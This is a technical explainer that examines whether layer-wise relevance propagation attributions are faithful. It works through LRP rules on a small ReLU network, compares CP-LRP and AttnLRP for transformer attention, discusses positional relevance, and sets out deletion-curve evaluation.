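# Are relevance-propagation attributions faithful? Spurious correlations and long inputs

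## What relevance propagation computes and what "faithful" means

An attribution gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to one output of a neural network. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the columns of a patient record. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the task formally in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network turns N numbers into one score per class, the user picks a class, and the method returns N values, one for each input number's contribution to that class's score. A heatmap displays these values in the shape of the input, usually with red for features that raised the score and blue for features that lowered it.

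Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an established way to compute such scores. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers. LRP starts with the output score and works backward through the layers. At each neuron, it splits the amount that has arrived there among the neurons that fed it, until every input feature has a share of the original score. A feature's share is its relevance, and all the shares for one input form a relevance map.

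People mostly want such maps to catch models that get good results for bad reasons. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes an image classifier that predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Test accuracy often fails to expose such a model, because the test photographs tend to carry the same tag. In that case the map correctly showed a fault in the model. A map can also highlight a feature that the model ignores, which is a fault of the attribution method. A reader can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct map.

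Anyone using relevance maps therefore needs to know whether relevance follows what the model uses, and whether it still does so when there are too many maps to inspect individually or when a single input runs to many thousands of words. The usual alternative to reading every map is to cluster them by computer, but Delzer and Bender found that the clustering tool they used struggled when the features were complex or some groups of images were very rare.

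### How the score travels backward

Most layers of a network do the same two things. Neuron j adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, together with a constant called the bias:

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

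Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the part of the sum that neuron i supplied. If neuron j holds relevance $R_j$, the ε-rule of Bach and colleagues passes to neuron i the amount

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

and the relevance of neuron i is the total of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. This is proportional sharing: a neuron that supplied 40% of the sum gets 40% of the relevance. The small positive number ε only keeps the fraction from blowing up when $z_j$ is close to zero. A neuron that pulled against the sum receives relevance of the opposite sign. Relevance goes through the ReLU itself unchanged, and a ReLU that outputs zero receives none, since it supplied nothing to the layer above. The whole process begins at the output, where the chosen class holds relevance equal to its own score and every other class holds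 zero.

Bach and colleagues built the method around a requirement called conservation. Relevance must add up to the same total at every layer, from the output f(x) down to the input features in layer 1:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

They define LRP by this constraint and present the rules as ways of meeting it. The ε-rule meets it only approximately. When $z_j$ is positive, neuron j passes on the fraction $1 - (b_j + \varepsilon)/(z_j + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance, and the bias and the stabiliser ε absorb the rest. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, describe the usual convention, which counts the bias as an additional neuron and treats its share as preserved. One can also spread that share evenly over the inputs or leave out the bias. So the scores in a map may well add up to less than the output score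 even when nothing has gone wrong.

The z⁺-rule shares relevance in proportion to the positive contributions alone, so a positive output score never produces negative relevance. The γ-rule multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ and leaves the negative weights unchanged. This gives plain proportional sharing at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derives the z⁺-rule from a Taylor expansion, a local linear approximation, applied separately at each neuron. Requiring every score to be positive assumes that nothing in the input counts against the chosen class, and Ancona and colleagues report that this assumption did not hold on their tasks. The case for the γ-rule is practical, because gradients in deep networks get noisy. Achtibat and colleagues use the rule to reduce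 noise in the attribution maps of image models, but not for language models, where they saw no noise.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + 2h_2$$

For the input (1, 2), h₁ is 3, h₂ is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

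With ε close to zero, relevance moves as follows. The output holds 5. Of this h₁ supplied 3 and h₂ supplied 2, so those are their relevances. Inside h₁, x₁ supplied 1 and x₂ supplied 2, and they get back exactly that. The other hidden neuron is less obvious. Its sum of 1 consists of +2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so the rule multiplies its relevance of 2 by 2/1 for x₁ and by −1/1 for x₂, which gives 4 and −2. In total x₁ receives 1 + 4 = 5 and x₂ receives 2 − 2 = 0. The relevance map is (5, 0), and it adds up to the score. (With ε = 1 the map would be roughly (2.3, 0.4), and the stabiliser would have absorbed nearly half of the score.)

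The map assigns x₂ a relevance of zero even though the network uses it. This input raises the output by 2 through h₁ and lowers it by 2 through h₂, and the map shows only the net effect.

Leave-one-out (LOO) is a more direct measurement. It consists of removing one feature, running the network again and recording how far the output falls:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

"Removing" an input can mean several things, and here it means setting the input to zero. Without x₁, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output is 2 and the leave-one-out score of x₁ is 3. Without x₂, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 2, so the output is still 5 and the score of x₂ is 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives (3, 0), while the ε-rule gave (5, 0).

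*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats leave-one-out as the reference that LRP ought to approximate, because leave-one-out depends only on the function a network computes, not on how the computation is arranged. In a purely linear network the two agree exactly. Without the two ReLUs in the example, setting x₁ to zero lowers h₂ to −1 and the output to 2 − 2 = 0, so leave-one-out also gives x₁ a score of 5. With the ReLUs in place, h₂ falls only to zero and the output only to 2.

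The gap is an error of slope. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed in *Not Just a Black Box* that in a ReLU network, the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient × input when ε is near zero and the biases are counted in the denominators. Gradient × input is the slope of the output with respect to a feature, multiplied by the feature's value. The two match because each hidden activation appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the input times the product of the weights along each active path, summed over the active paths. For x₁, the path through h₁ contributes 1 and the path through h₂ contributes 2 · 2 = 4, which again gives 5.

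Ancona and colleagues write leave-one-out in a similar form, as the feature's value times the *average* slope as the feature grows from zero to that value. As x₁ grows from 0 to 1 with x₂ fixed at 2, h₂ stays at zero until x₁ reaches 0.5. The slope is 1 over the first half and 5 over the second, so the average slope is 3, as is the leave-one-out score. The ε-rule in effect applies the slope at the end point to the whole distance.

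Gradient × input can also give a score of zero to features that affect the output. Shrikumar and colleagues construct a small network in which two inputs of −1 switch a ReLU off. Both gradients are then zero, so both features score zero, even though the output is 0.1, compared with 0.5 when both inputs are zero.

The leave-one-out scores (3, 0) are not necessarily the true answer, though, because they add up to 3, while removing both inputs together lowers the output by 5. x₁ alone would produce an output of 5, x₂ alone would produce 2, and the two together also produce 5. No pair of numbers, one per input, can express all of that. Real images have the same problem. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and found that the resulting map depended on the size of the square, with the main subject standing out only for the larger ones.

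The table gives the scores that the three LRP rules and the main rival methods assign in the example.

| Method | What it computes | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule (ε near 0) | Shares in proportion to all contributions | (5, 0) |
| LRP, γ-rule (γ = 1) | The same, with positive weights doubled | (3.67, 1.33) |
| LRP, z⁺-rule | Shares in proportion to positive contributions only | (3, 2) |
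| Gradient × input | Slope at the input, times the input | (5, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope on the straight line from a baseline (here zero) to the input, times the distance | (5, 0) |
| Occlusion | Fall in the output after covering a feature or patch with a neutral value; leave-one-out when it covers one feature at a time | (3, 0) |

Integrated gradients agrees with gradient × input only because neither ReLU switches on or off along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The z⁺-rule differs from the other methods. It gives x₂ a relevance of 2 because it drops the negative contribution to h₂, even though setting x₂ to zero doesn't change the output. Each of the three LRP maps sums to 5.

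### Faithful, plausible, or neither

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it makes sense to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to keep the two apart. To show the danger of confusing them, they give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

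They also imagine a deliberately useless system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking maps and so make better decisions with the system than without it. But none of the maps would have anything to do with the model's computation, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness.

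Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the map. They also rule out comparison with human annotations. A faithful map of the horse classifier would do badly in such a comparison, because it puts its relevance on the copyright tag, while an annotator would outline the horse. Achtibat and colleagues measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. They test faithfulness by altering the input and watching the model's output, and plausibility by checking whether relevance falls on the annotated answer in a question-answering dataset.

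Conservation guarantees neither property. Montavon and colleagues give two recipes that satisfy it for every image. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels, and the other assigns the whole score to the first pixel. Both ignore which pixels the network uses. In the two-input network, the first-pixel recipe happens to produce (5, 0), the same map as the ε-rule. But if the input changes to (0, 2), the output is 2 and the ε-rule gives (0, 2), while the recipe gives (2, 0), assigning the whole score to x₁ even though x₁ is zero.

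Bach and colleagues made the same point when they introduced LRP. They gave a formula that satisfies conservation but assigns every feature the sign of the prediction, so no feature can ever count against the prediction. Conservation does give the scores a scale, so each one can be read as a portion of the output. Achtibat and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting conservation.

Since nobody can observe directly what a model used, every test of faithfulness is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and might capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier sorted the assumptions into three:

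- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that gives them different maps is unfaithful.
- Similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar maps.
- The parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Tests that delete the top-ranked features and watch the output rest on this.

At least two of these assumptions look doubtful. Two networks can reach the same answers by different computations, so maps of their computations should differ. The independence assumption fails in the two-input example, where removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 when x₂ is present and by 5 when it is absent. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the field relies on this assumption, but they do not necessarily endorse it.

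They also argue against verdicts of "faithful" or "unfaithful". A map simplifies the model, so it will always misrepresent the model on some input, and finding such an input proves little. It is more useful to know for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough. By that standard, the example above is not enough to reject LRP, because it shows only an overestimate of 2 on one input, relative to leave-one-out. It does not show how often such overestimates occur, or how large they are, in a network with billions of weights.

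### The parts of a transformer

Most of those large networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer for text works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Its attention layers move information between tokens. From each token's vector such a layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key gives a raw score for the pair. The softmax function then turns each token's row of raw scores into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating every score and dividing by the total. These are the attention weights, and they set how much of each token's value goes into the new vector. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, the layer computes

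$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

These formulas do not depend on the order of the tokens, so the model also needs a positional encoding. This is a set of numbers that marks each token's position and is incorporated into either the token vectors or the queries and keys.

A logit is a raw score that goes into a softmax. The layers contain attention logits, and at the top the model produces one logit for every possible next token or class, which a last softmax converts into probabilities. Achtibat and colleagues start the backward pass at the output logit and leave out the last softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues explain the problem with starting after such a function, using the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If one feature alone raises the sigmoid's input to 100, their own method gives it a contribution of 0.5 to the final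 output. If a second, equally strong feature is added, each contribution drops to 0.25, although the first feature has not changed. The first feature's contribution to the sigmoid's input is 100 in both cases.

The model represents each token as a vector, so a token's relevance is the sum of the relevance scores of the vector's entries, much as Montavon and colleagues sum relevance over a pixel's colour channels.

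Attention rollout, an attribution method specific to transformers, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the top layer. You et al. object that it ignores the value vectors and everything else outside the attention weights. Achtibat et al. add that its maps are not specific to the output being explained.

LRP covers the whole network, but the ε-rule was made for weighted sums with fixed weights. In attention, both factors of the product AV depend on the input, and the softmax is not a weighted sum, so LRP needs further rules, which researchers disagree about. They extend LRP to attention anyway because it takes much less computation than leave-one-out on long prompts. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, leave-one-out takes 10,000 additional runs of the model, while LRP takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of length,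 or two forward passes and one backward pass when memory is limited.

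## Choosing the propagation rules for a transformer

Running LRP on a transformer requires choosing rules for the attention layers, and the choice changes the relevance map. Researchers mostly use two sets of rules. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants and propagates relevance only through the values, a method later papers call CP-LRP. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues) also propagates relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

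### Why attention needs its own rules

Gradient × input, which matches the ε-rule in an ordinary ReLU network, double-counts relevance when an attention weight multiplies a value, because both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.75 and the value is 8, their product is 6. Gradient × input assigns 6 to the weight (0.75 times a slope of 8) and 6 to the value (8 times a slope of 0.75), for a total of 12, twice the product.

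In a whole attention head, softmax included, the size of the error varies with the input. Ali and colleagues treat gradient × input as a propagation rule and compare the relevance at the two ends of the head. If the token vectors and the attention logits are centred around zero, they get

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

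Here the $x_i$ are the tokens the head reads from, the $x'_j$ are the tokens that supply the queries, and the $y_j$ are the outputs. The last term contains the covariance between the attention logits $q_{:j}$ and the token vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. The head computes its logits from those same vectors, so the covariance is rarely zero. As a result, some heads get too much weight in the map and others too little.

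LayerNorm, which transformers apply throughout, is a bigger problem. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations barely changes the output, so the slope in that direction is close to zero, and so is the total of input times slope. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that passes through the layer is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where ε is the layer's own small constant, not the LRP rule's stabiliser. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, this fraction is about a millionth.

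### CP-LRP: hold the weights fixed

CP-LRP removes the product by treating one of its factors as a constant. Write $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$ for entry p of the head's output at token j. With $A_{ji}$ fixed, this is an ordinary weighted sum of values, and the ε-rule applies:

$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(O_{jp})}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{A_{ji}} = 0$$

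The attention weights receive no relevance, so the softmax needs no rule, and the queries and keys also receive none. In LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues likewise treat the division by the standard deviation as multiplication by a constant. To implement both rules, the programmer marks the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators as constants, which takes a single call in most deep-learning libraries, and then runs gradient × input. This requires no more computation than an ordinary gradient.

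They justify the attention rule partly by precedent. Researchers had already treated the gates of LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network, as constants, which gave better maps than plain gradients. The rule also restores conservation. On two transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits, the CP-LRP scores added up to nearly the output score, whereas the gradient × input totals for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the output.

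Of the two changes, the LayerNorm rule produced most of the gain in tests by Ali and colleagues. The tests start from a sentence of blanks and restore the tokens in order of relevance, while tracking the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the area under the probability curve was 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with the attention rule alone, 0.907 with the LayerNorm rule alone and 0.908 with both. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention rule alone made the score slightly worse (0.911, from 0.920). AttnLRP treats LayerNorm in the same way, so the two approaches differ in how they handle attention, which mattered less, at least in those models.

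### AttnLRP: split, then go through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues keep the attention weights in the computation and work backward in three steps.

At the product of weights and values, each term $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ first gets its share of the sum, as under the ε-rule. The term then divides that share equally between its two factors:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(O_{jp})}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(O_{jp})}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

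The equal split follows from Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order of switching the factors on. Starting with both factors at zero, switching on the first changes nothing, and switching on the second produces the whole product. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the product. The same argument gives each of N factors a share of 1/N.

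The relevance on the attention weights then has to pass back through the softmax to the logits $Z_{ji}$. Achtibat and colleagues replace the softmax with its local linear approximation, which gives

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Big)$$

This step does not conserve relevance among the logits, and they argue that it shouldn't. A softmax over N tokens outputs 1/N for each token even when every logit is zero, much as a layer with a bias has a nonzero output when its input is zero. Part of the relevance therefore goes to a hidden bias term. Earlier LRP variants assigned all the relevance to the logits, and most of them can become numerically unstable.

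The last step splits each logit's relevance equally between query and key. With $c_{jir} = Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}$ for the contribution of entry r to the logit,

$$R_{Q_{jr}} = \sum_i \frac{c_{jir}}{2Z_{ji} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(Z_{ji})}\,R_{Z_{ji}}, \qquad R_{K_{ir}} = \sum_j \frac{c_{jir}}{2Z_{ji} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(Z_{ji})}\,R_{Z_{ji}}$$

A head with one query and two tokens shows how much the rule sets can differ. If the logits are 1.1 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. With values of 8 and 4, the output is 6 + 1 = 7. CP-LRP assigns 6 to the first token's value and 1 to the second's. AttnLRP assigns 3 and 0.5 to the values and the same amounts to the corresponding attention weights. At the softmax, the first logit receives 1.1 × (3 − 0.75 × 3.5), or about 0.4, and the second receives nothing because it is zero. The query and the first token's key then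 get about 0.2 each. Only 3.9 of the original 7 reaches the values, query and key, and the hidden bias absorbs the other 3.1.

Masking the first token lowers the output to 4, so its leave-one-out score is 3. Masking the second raises the output to 8, because the first token then gets all the attention, so the second token's score is −1. Both rule sets give the second token positive relevance.

### What each side holds against the other

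Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP leaves out part of the computation. In a prompt that contains a passage and a question about it, the question may determine which part of the passage an attention head attends to, while the passage supplies the content that the head copies. In that head, CP-LRP assigns relevance to the copied content but none to the question for directing the attention. Researchers also can't use CP-LRP to study the queries and keys themselves.

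Measurements by Achtibat and colleagues favour AttnLRP. They score a map by the area between two curves, one for replacing the least relevant tokens first and one for replacing the most relevant first. A larger area is better. For LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85 on next-word prediction in Wikipedia text, and 2.50 and 1.72 on IMDB reviews. For an image transformer, the choice between the ε-rule and the γ-rule in the linear layers mattered far more than the choice of attention rule. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, while AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the γ-rule.

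On a question-answering dataset, the top-ranked token for Mixtral 8x7B fell inside the annotated answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. This test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Mixtral also has routing layers with their own softmaxes, which choose the parts of the network that process each token, so its large gap can't be assumed to come from attention alone.

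Most of the criticism of AttnLRP comes from You and colleagues, who argue that the equal split depends on how a programmer happens to write the computation, and that the softmax rule introduces errors that CP-LRP avoids by not using that rule.

### The same function, different relevance

The function $f = x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 at the input (2, 3, 4). If a program multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then by $x_3$, the equal split, applied backward from the output, gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$. That second 12 is then split into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the program multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each, even though the output and all the gradients are the same.

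The table sets these results of You and colleagues beside what other ways of computing the scores give for the same input.

| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split, one product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed factors as in CP-LRP, with $x_3$ as the value | 0 | 0 | 24 |
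| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. The equal split violates this whenever a program multiplies three or more factors two at a time. CP-LRP gives the same answer for both groupings, but only because someone has decided in advance to treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as weights. Leave-one-out is also invariant, but its scores add up to 72, so no method that conserves an output of 24 could reproduce them.

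### The test on handwritten digits

To test whether this matters beyond a three-number example, You and colleagues built two small networks with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The attention output is then the matrix product $QK^\top V$, which one network computed as $(QK^\top)V$ and the other as $Q(K^\top V)$. The networks shared all their weights, so they computed the same function.

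The task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with each image shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels and read as a sequence of 196 tokens. The networks classified 85% of the digits correctly. You and your colleagues set one pixel at a time to zero to get the leave-one-out scores. You then computed the correlation between pairs of maps for each image and averaged it over the images.

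| Method | Agreement between the two networks | Agreement with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 for one network, −0.07 for the other |

AttnLRP produces different maps for the two networks even though they behave identically. The maps differ much more from leave-one-out than from each other, so the order of multiplication is probably not the main reason AttnLRP does badly here.

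Integrated gradients passes the invariance test perfectly but correlates negatively with leave-one-out. You et al. conclude that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful. I would put little weight on the correlation's negative sign, because they rescaled every map to sum to one before computing the correlations, which would have reversed the sign of any map whose total was negative.

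Invariance is not sufficient. Montavon and colleagues describe a recipe that assigns the whole score to the first pixel, which is perfectly invariant because it depends only on the output, but useless. Whether invariance is necessary is more debatable, because maps of two different computations could reasonably differ. That argument is weak when the two networks share every weight and differ only in where the brackets go. A programmer might choose the brackets for speed, and a user of the map would have no reason to care.

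The result applies directly to models that use linear attention, but its relevance to other transformers is unclear. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents regrouping them, and You and colleagues say only that standard attention may also violate invariance. For models that use it, the result shows that the equal split is a convention, but not how much damage the convention does in a trained language model.

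### Two possible errors in the softmax rule

You et al. propose two ways the softmax rule could go wrong, one of which concerns default attention. If all the logits are equal, the head spreads its attention evenly, whatever the tokens contain, and LRP spreads relevance evenly too. If the features are all close to zero, removing any of them changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out gives scores near zero.

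The other is a linearisation error, much like the ε-rule's error of slope at a ReLU. The softmax rule applies the slope at the current logits to a change as large as removing a token. In the earlier example of a head with values of 8 and 4, if both logits are 10, the weights are 0.5 each and the output is 6. The softmax rule gives the first logit 10 × (2 − 0.5 × 3) = 5 and the second −5. But the output is always a weighted average of 8 and 4, so changing the attention weights can move it by at most 2. Logits of 20 would double the rule's scores to 10 and −10 without changing that limit.

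Evidence for these errors is indirect. In BERT, an older language model, CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, and the difference was clear on short film-review sentences. But switching to CP-LRP removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison can't separate their effects or show which softmax error is involved.

### Relevance for position

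Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods give the positional encoding no relevance of its own. Their method redefines the input as pairs of a token and its position, and collects positional relevance separately at every layer.

Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to each token's embedding $E_i$ before the first layer. For these, Bakish and colleagues apply the ε-rule to the addition. If $z_i = E_i + P_i$ holds relevance $R(z_i)$, the position receives

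$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, the positional part made up 9% to 22% of all relevance. A map that reports only the embedding's part omits this share. The stopping point of the backward pass determines whether a map includes it. Ali and colleagues stop at the vectors that already contain the position, so their token scores include both parts.

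Most current language models use rotary encoding instead, which multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix that depends on the token's position. AttnLRP normally treats the rotation as a fixed weight and passes all the relevance on to the query and key. Bakish and colleagues treat it as another factor in a product, so it takes half of the relevance at the rotated query $\tilde{Q}_i$ and the rotated key $\tilde{K}_i$:

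$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{Q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{K}_i)$$

A token's final score is the sum of its positional relevance from all layers and the relevance of its embedding, counting only the positive entries of each.

Bakish and colleagues argue that the older rules are unfaithful, using a two-token model whose query, key and value weights are all zero. Its output comes from a bias and from the distance between the tokens. AttnLRP gives both tokens a score of zero, which they count as a failure because position alone determines the output. But replacing either token with a different word would change nothing, so zero is correct if the user wants to know which words mattered. A user therefore has to decide whether the map should show the effect of the words alone or also of their positions.

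Their gains over AttnLRP vary widely. The preprint uses the same restoring test as Ali and colleagues, and also measures error as the squared difference between the model's output on the partly restored text and on the full text. For LLaMA 2-7B on IMDB reviews, the area under the curve rose from 0.779 to 0.796 and the error fell by 14.5%. For LLaMA 3-8B without fine-tuning, the error fell by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on next-word prediction. The text of the preprint also claims a 51% reduction for the small model Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure is for the variant that uses positional relevance alone. The combined method reduced the error by 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92. On the image models, it did better than AttnLRP when the least relevant patches were removed first, but worse in half of the comparisons when the most relevant were removed first.

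The variant with positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP on the language models. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign of how much position matters. The formula for rotary encoding allows another interpretation, because its positional relevance is half of the relevance that reaches the queries and keys, which depends heavily on the tokens' content. Some of the gain may come from collecting query and key relevance at every layer instead of sending it down to the embeddings. The equal split also raises the grouping problem again, since the shares depend on how the logit is factored. Two rotations, one on the query and one on the key, together take half of a logit's relevance. If the same logit were written as a product of three factors, with a single rotation for the distance between the tokens, that rotation would take a third.

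### Which rules to use, and what to report with the map

CP-LRP is simpler, with one fewer approximation, and has the better record for estimating leave-one-out effects. AttnLRP suits users who need relevance for queries and keys, and it did better in Achtibat and colleagues' replacement tests on larger language models. The rules for position make most sense when the question involves order or layout. Bakish and colleagues built theirs on top of AttnLRP, and the rotary version can't be combined with CP-LRP because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys. When there is no clear reason to prefer CP-LRP or AttnLRP, running both takes little compute, and a conclusion that holds under only one of them needs other support.

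A report should give the propagation rule for every type of layer, including normalisation, and the value of γ if the γ-rule is used, because the name of the rule set isn't enough to reproduce a relevance map. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP implementations for transformers applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the layers between them.

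It should also specify which operations the program merges. In image networks, researchers often fold a batch-normalisation layer into the convolution before it, because LRP otherwise gives different maps for the merged and unmerged versions. You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single units for the same reason, but have not tested this. Merging also matters for automated tools. The method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) passes relevance through the graph of operations that the software records during the forward pass, so the map depends on how the code groups those operations.

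You et al. set the stabiliser ε to 10⁻⁶ for the digit networks, which absorbs almost no relevance unless a denominator is tiny. Numerical precision also matters, because when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, a small rounding difference in their sum can greatly change the shares. Achtibat et al. leave open how quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, affects attributions. Bakish et al. ran AttnLRP on a quantised LLaMA 2-7B and got an area under the restoring curve of 0.774, compared with 0.779 for the original model. This is mildly reassuring, but it compares test scores rather than the attribution maps themselves.

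Finally, a report should describe anything done to the scores after propagation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP to forecasting models, using a modified gradient × input that equals the ε-rule only up to a rescaling at each layer. It then averages the absolute scores over many inputs. These averages can rank features, but they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and they aren't portions of the output score.

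## Testing a relevance map by removing inputs

If the highest-ranked features in a relevance map determine the output, removing them should lower the output quickly, and removing the lowest-ranked features should make little difference. Anyone who can run the model can check this. Much of the evidence about LRP rules for transformers comes from such removal tests. Two versions of the test are common, and they can rank AttnLRP and CP-LRP in opposite orders on the same model.

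### Deletion curves

To draw a deletion curve, one removes the features one at a time, from most to least relevant, until none remain, and records the model's output after each removal. This is called the MoRF curve, for "most relevant first". Starting again from the full input and removing the features in the opposite order gives the LeRF curve, for "least relevant first". A good map has a MoRF curve that drops early and a LeRF curve that stays high for a long time.

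The usual summary is the area between the two curves. With N features, and $x^{(k)}$ for the input after k removals,

$$A_{\text{MoRF}} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big), \qquad A_{\text{LeRF}} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big), \qquad \Delta = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$$

Papers may scale the areas differently, but a larger gap Δ is better either way.

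The two-input network $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$ outputs 5 for the input (1, 2). Setting x₁ to zero first and x₂ second gives outputs of 5, 2 and 0, which average 2.33. The opposite order gives 5, 5 and 0, which average 3.33. Every method that ranks x₁ above x₂ therefore has a gap of 1 between the two averages, including the ε-rule with scores of (5, 0), the z⁺-rule with (3, 2) and leave-one-out with (3, 0). The removal curves depend only on the order of the features, so they can't show which of these three sets of scores is most accurate.

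Ali and colleagues, and later Bakish and colleagues, restored tokens to a blank text instead of deleting them from a full one. If both procedures use the same blanks, restoring the three most relevant of ten tokens gives the model the same input as deleting the seven least relevant. The restoring curve is therefore the LeRF curve in reverse, and it omits the MoRF half of the test.

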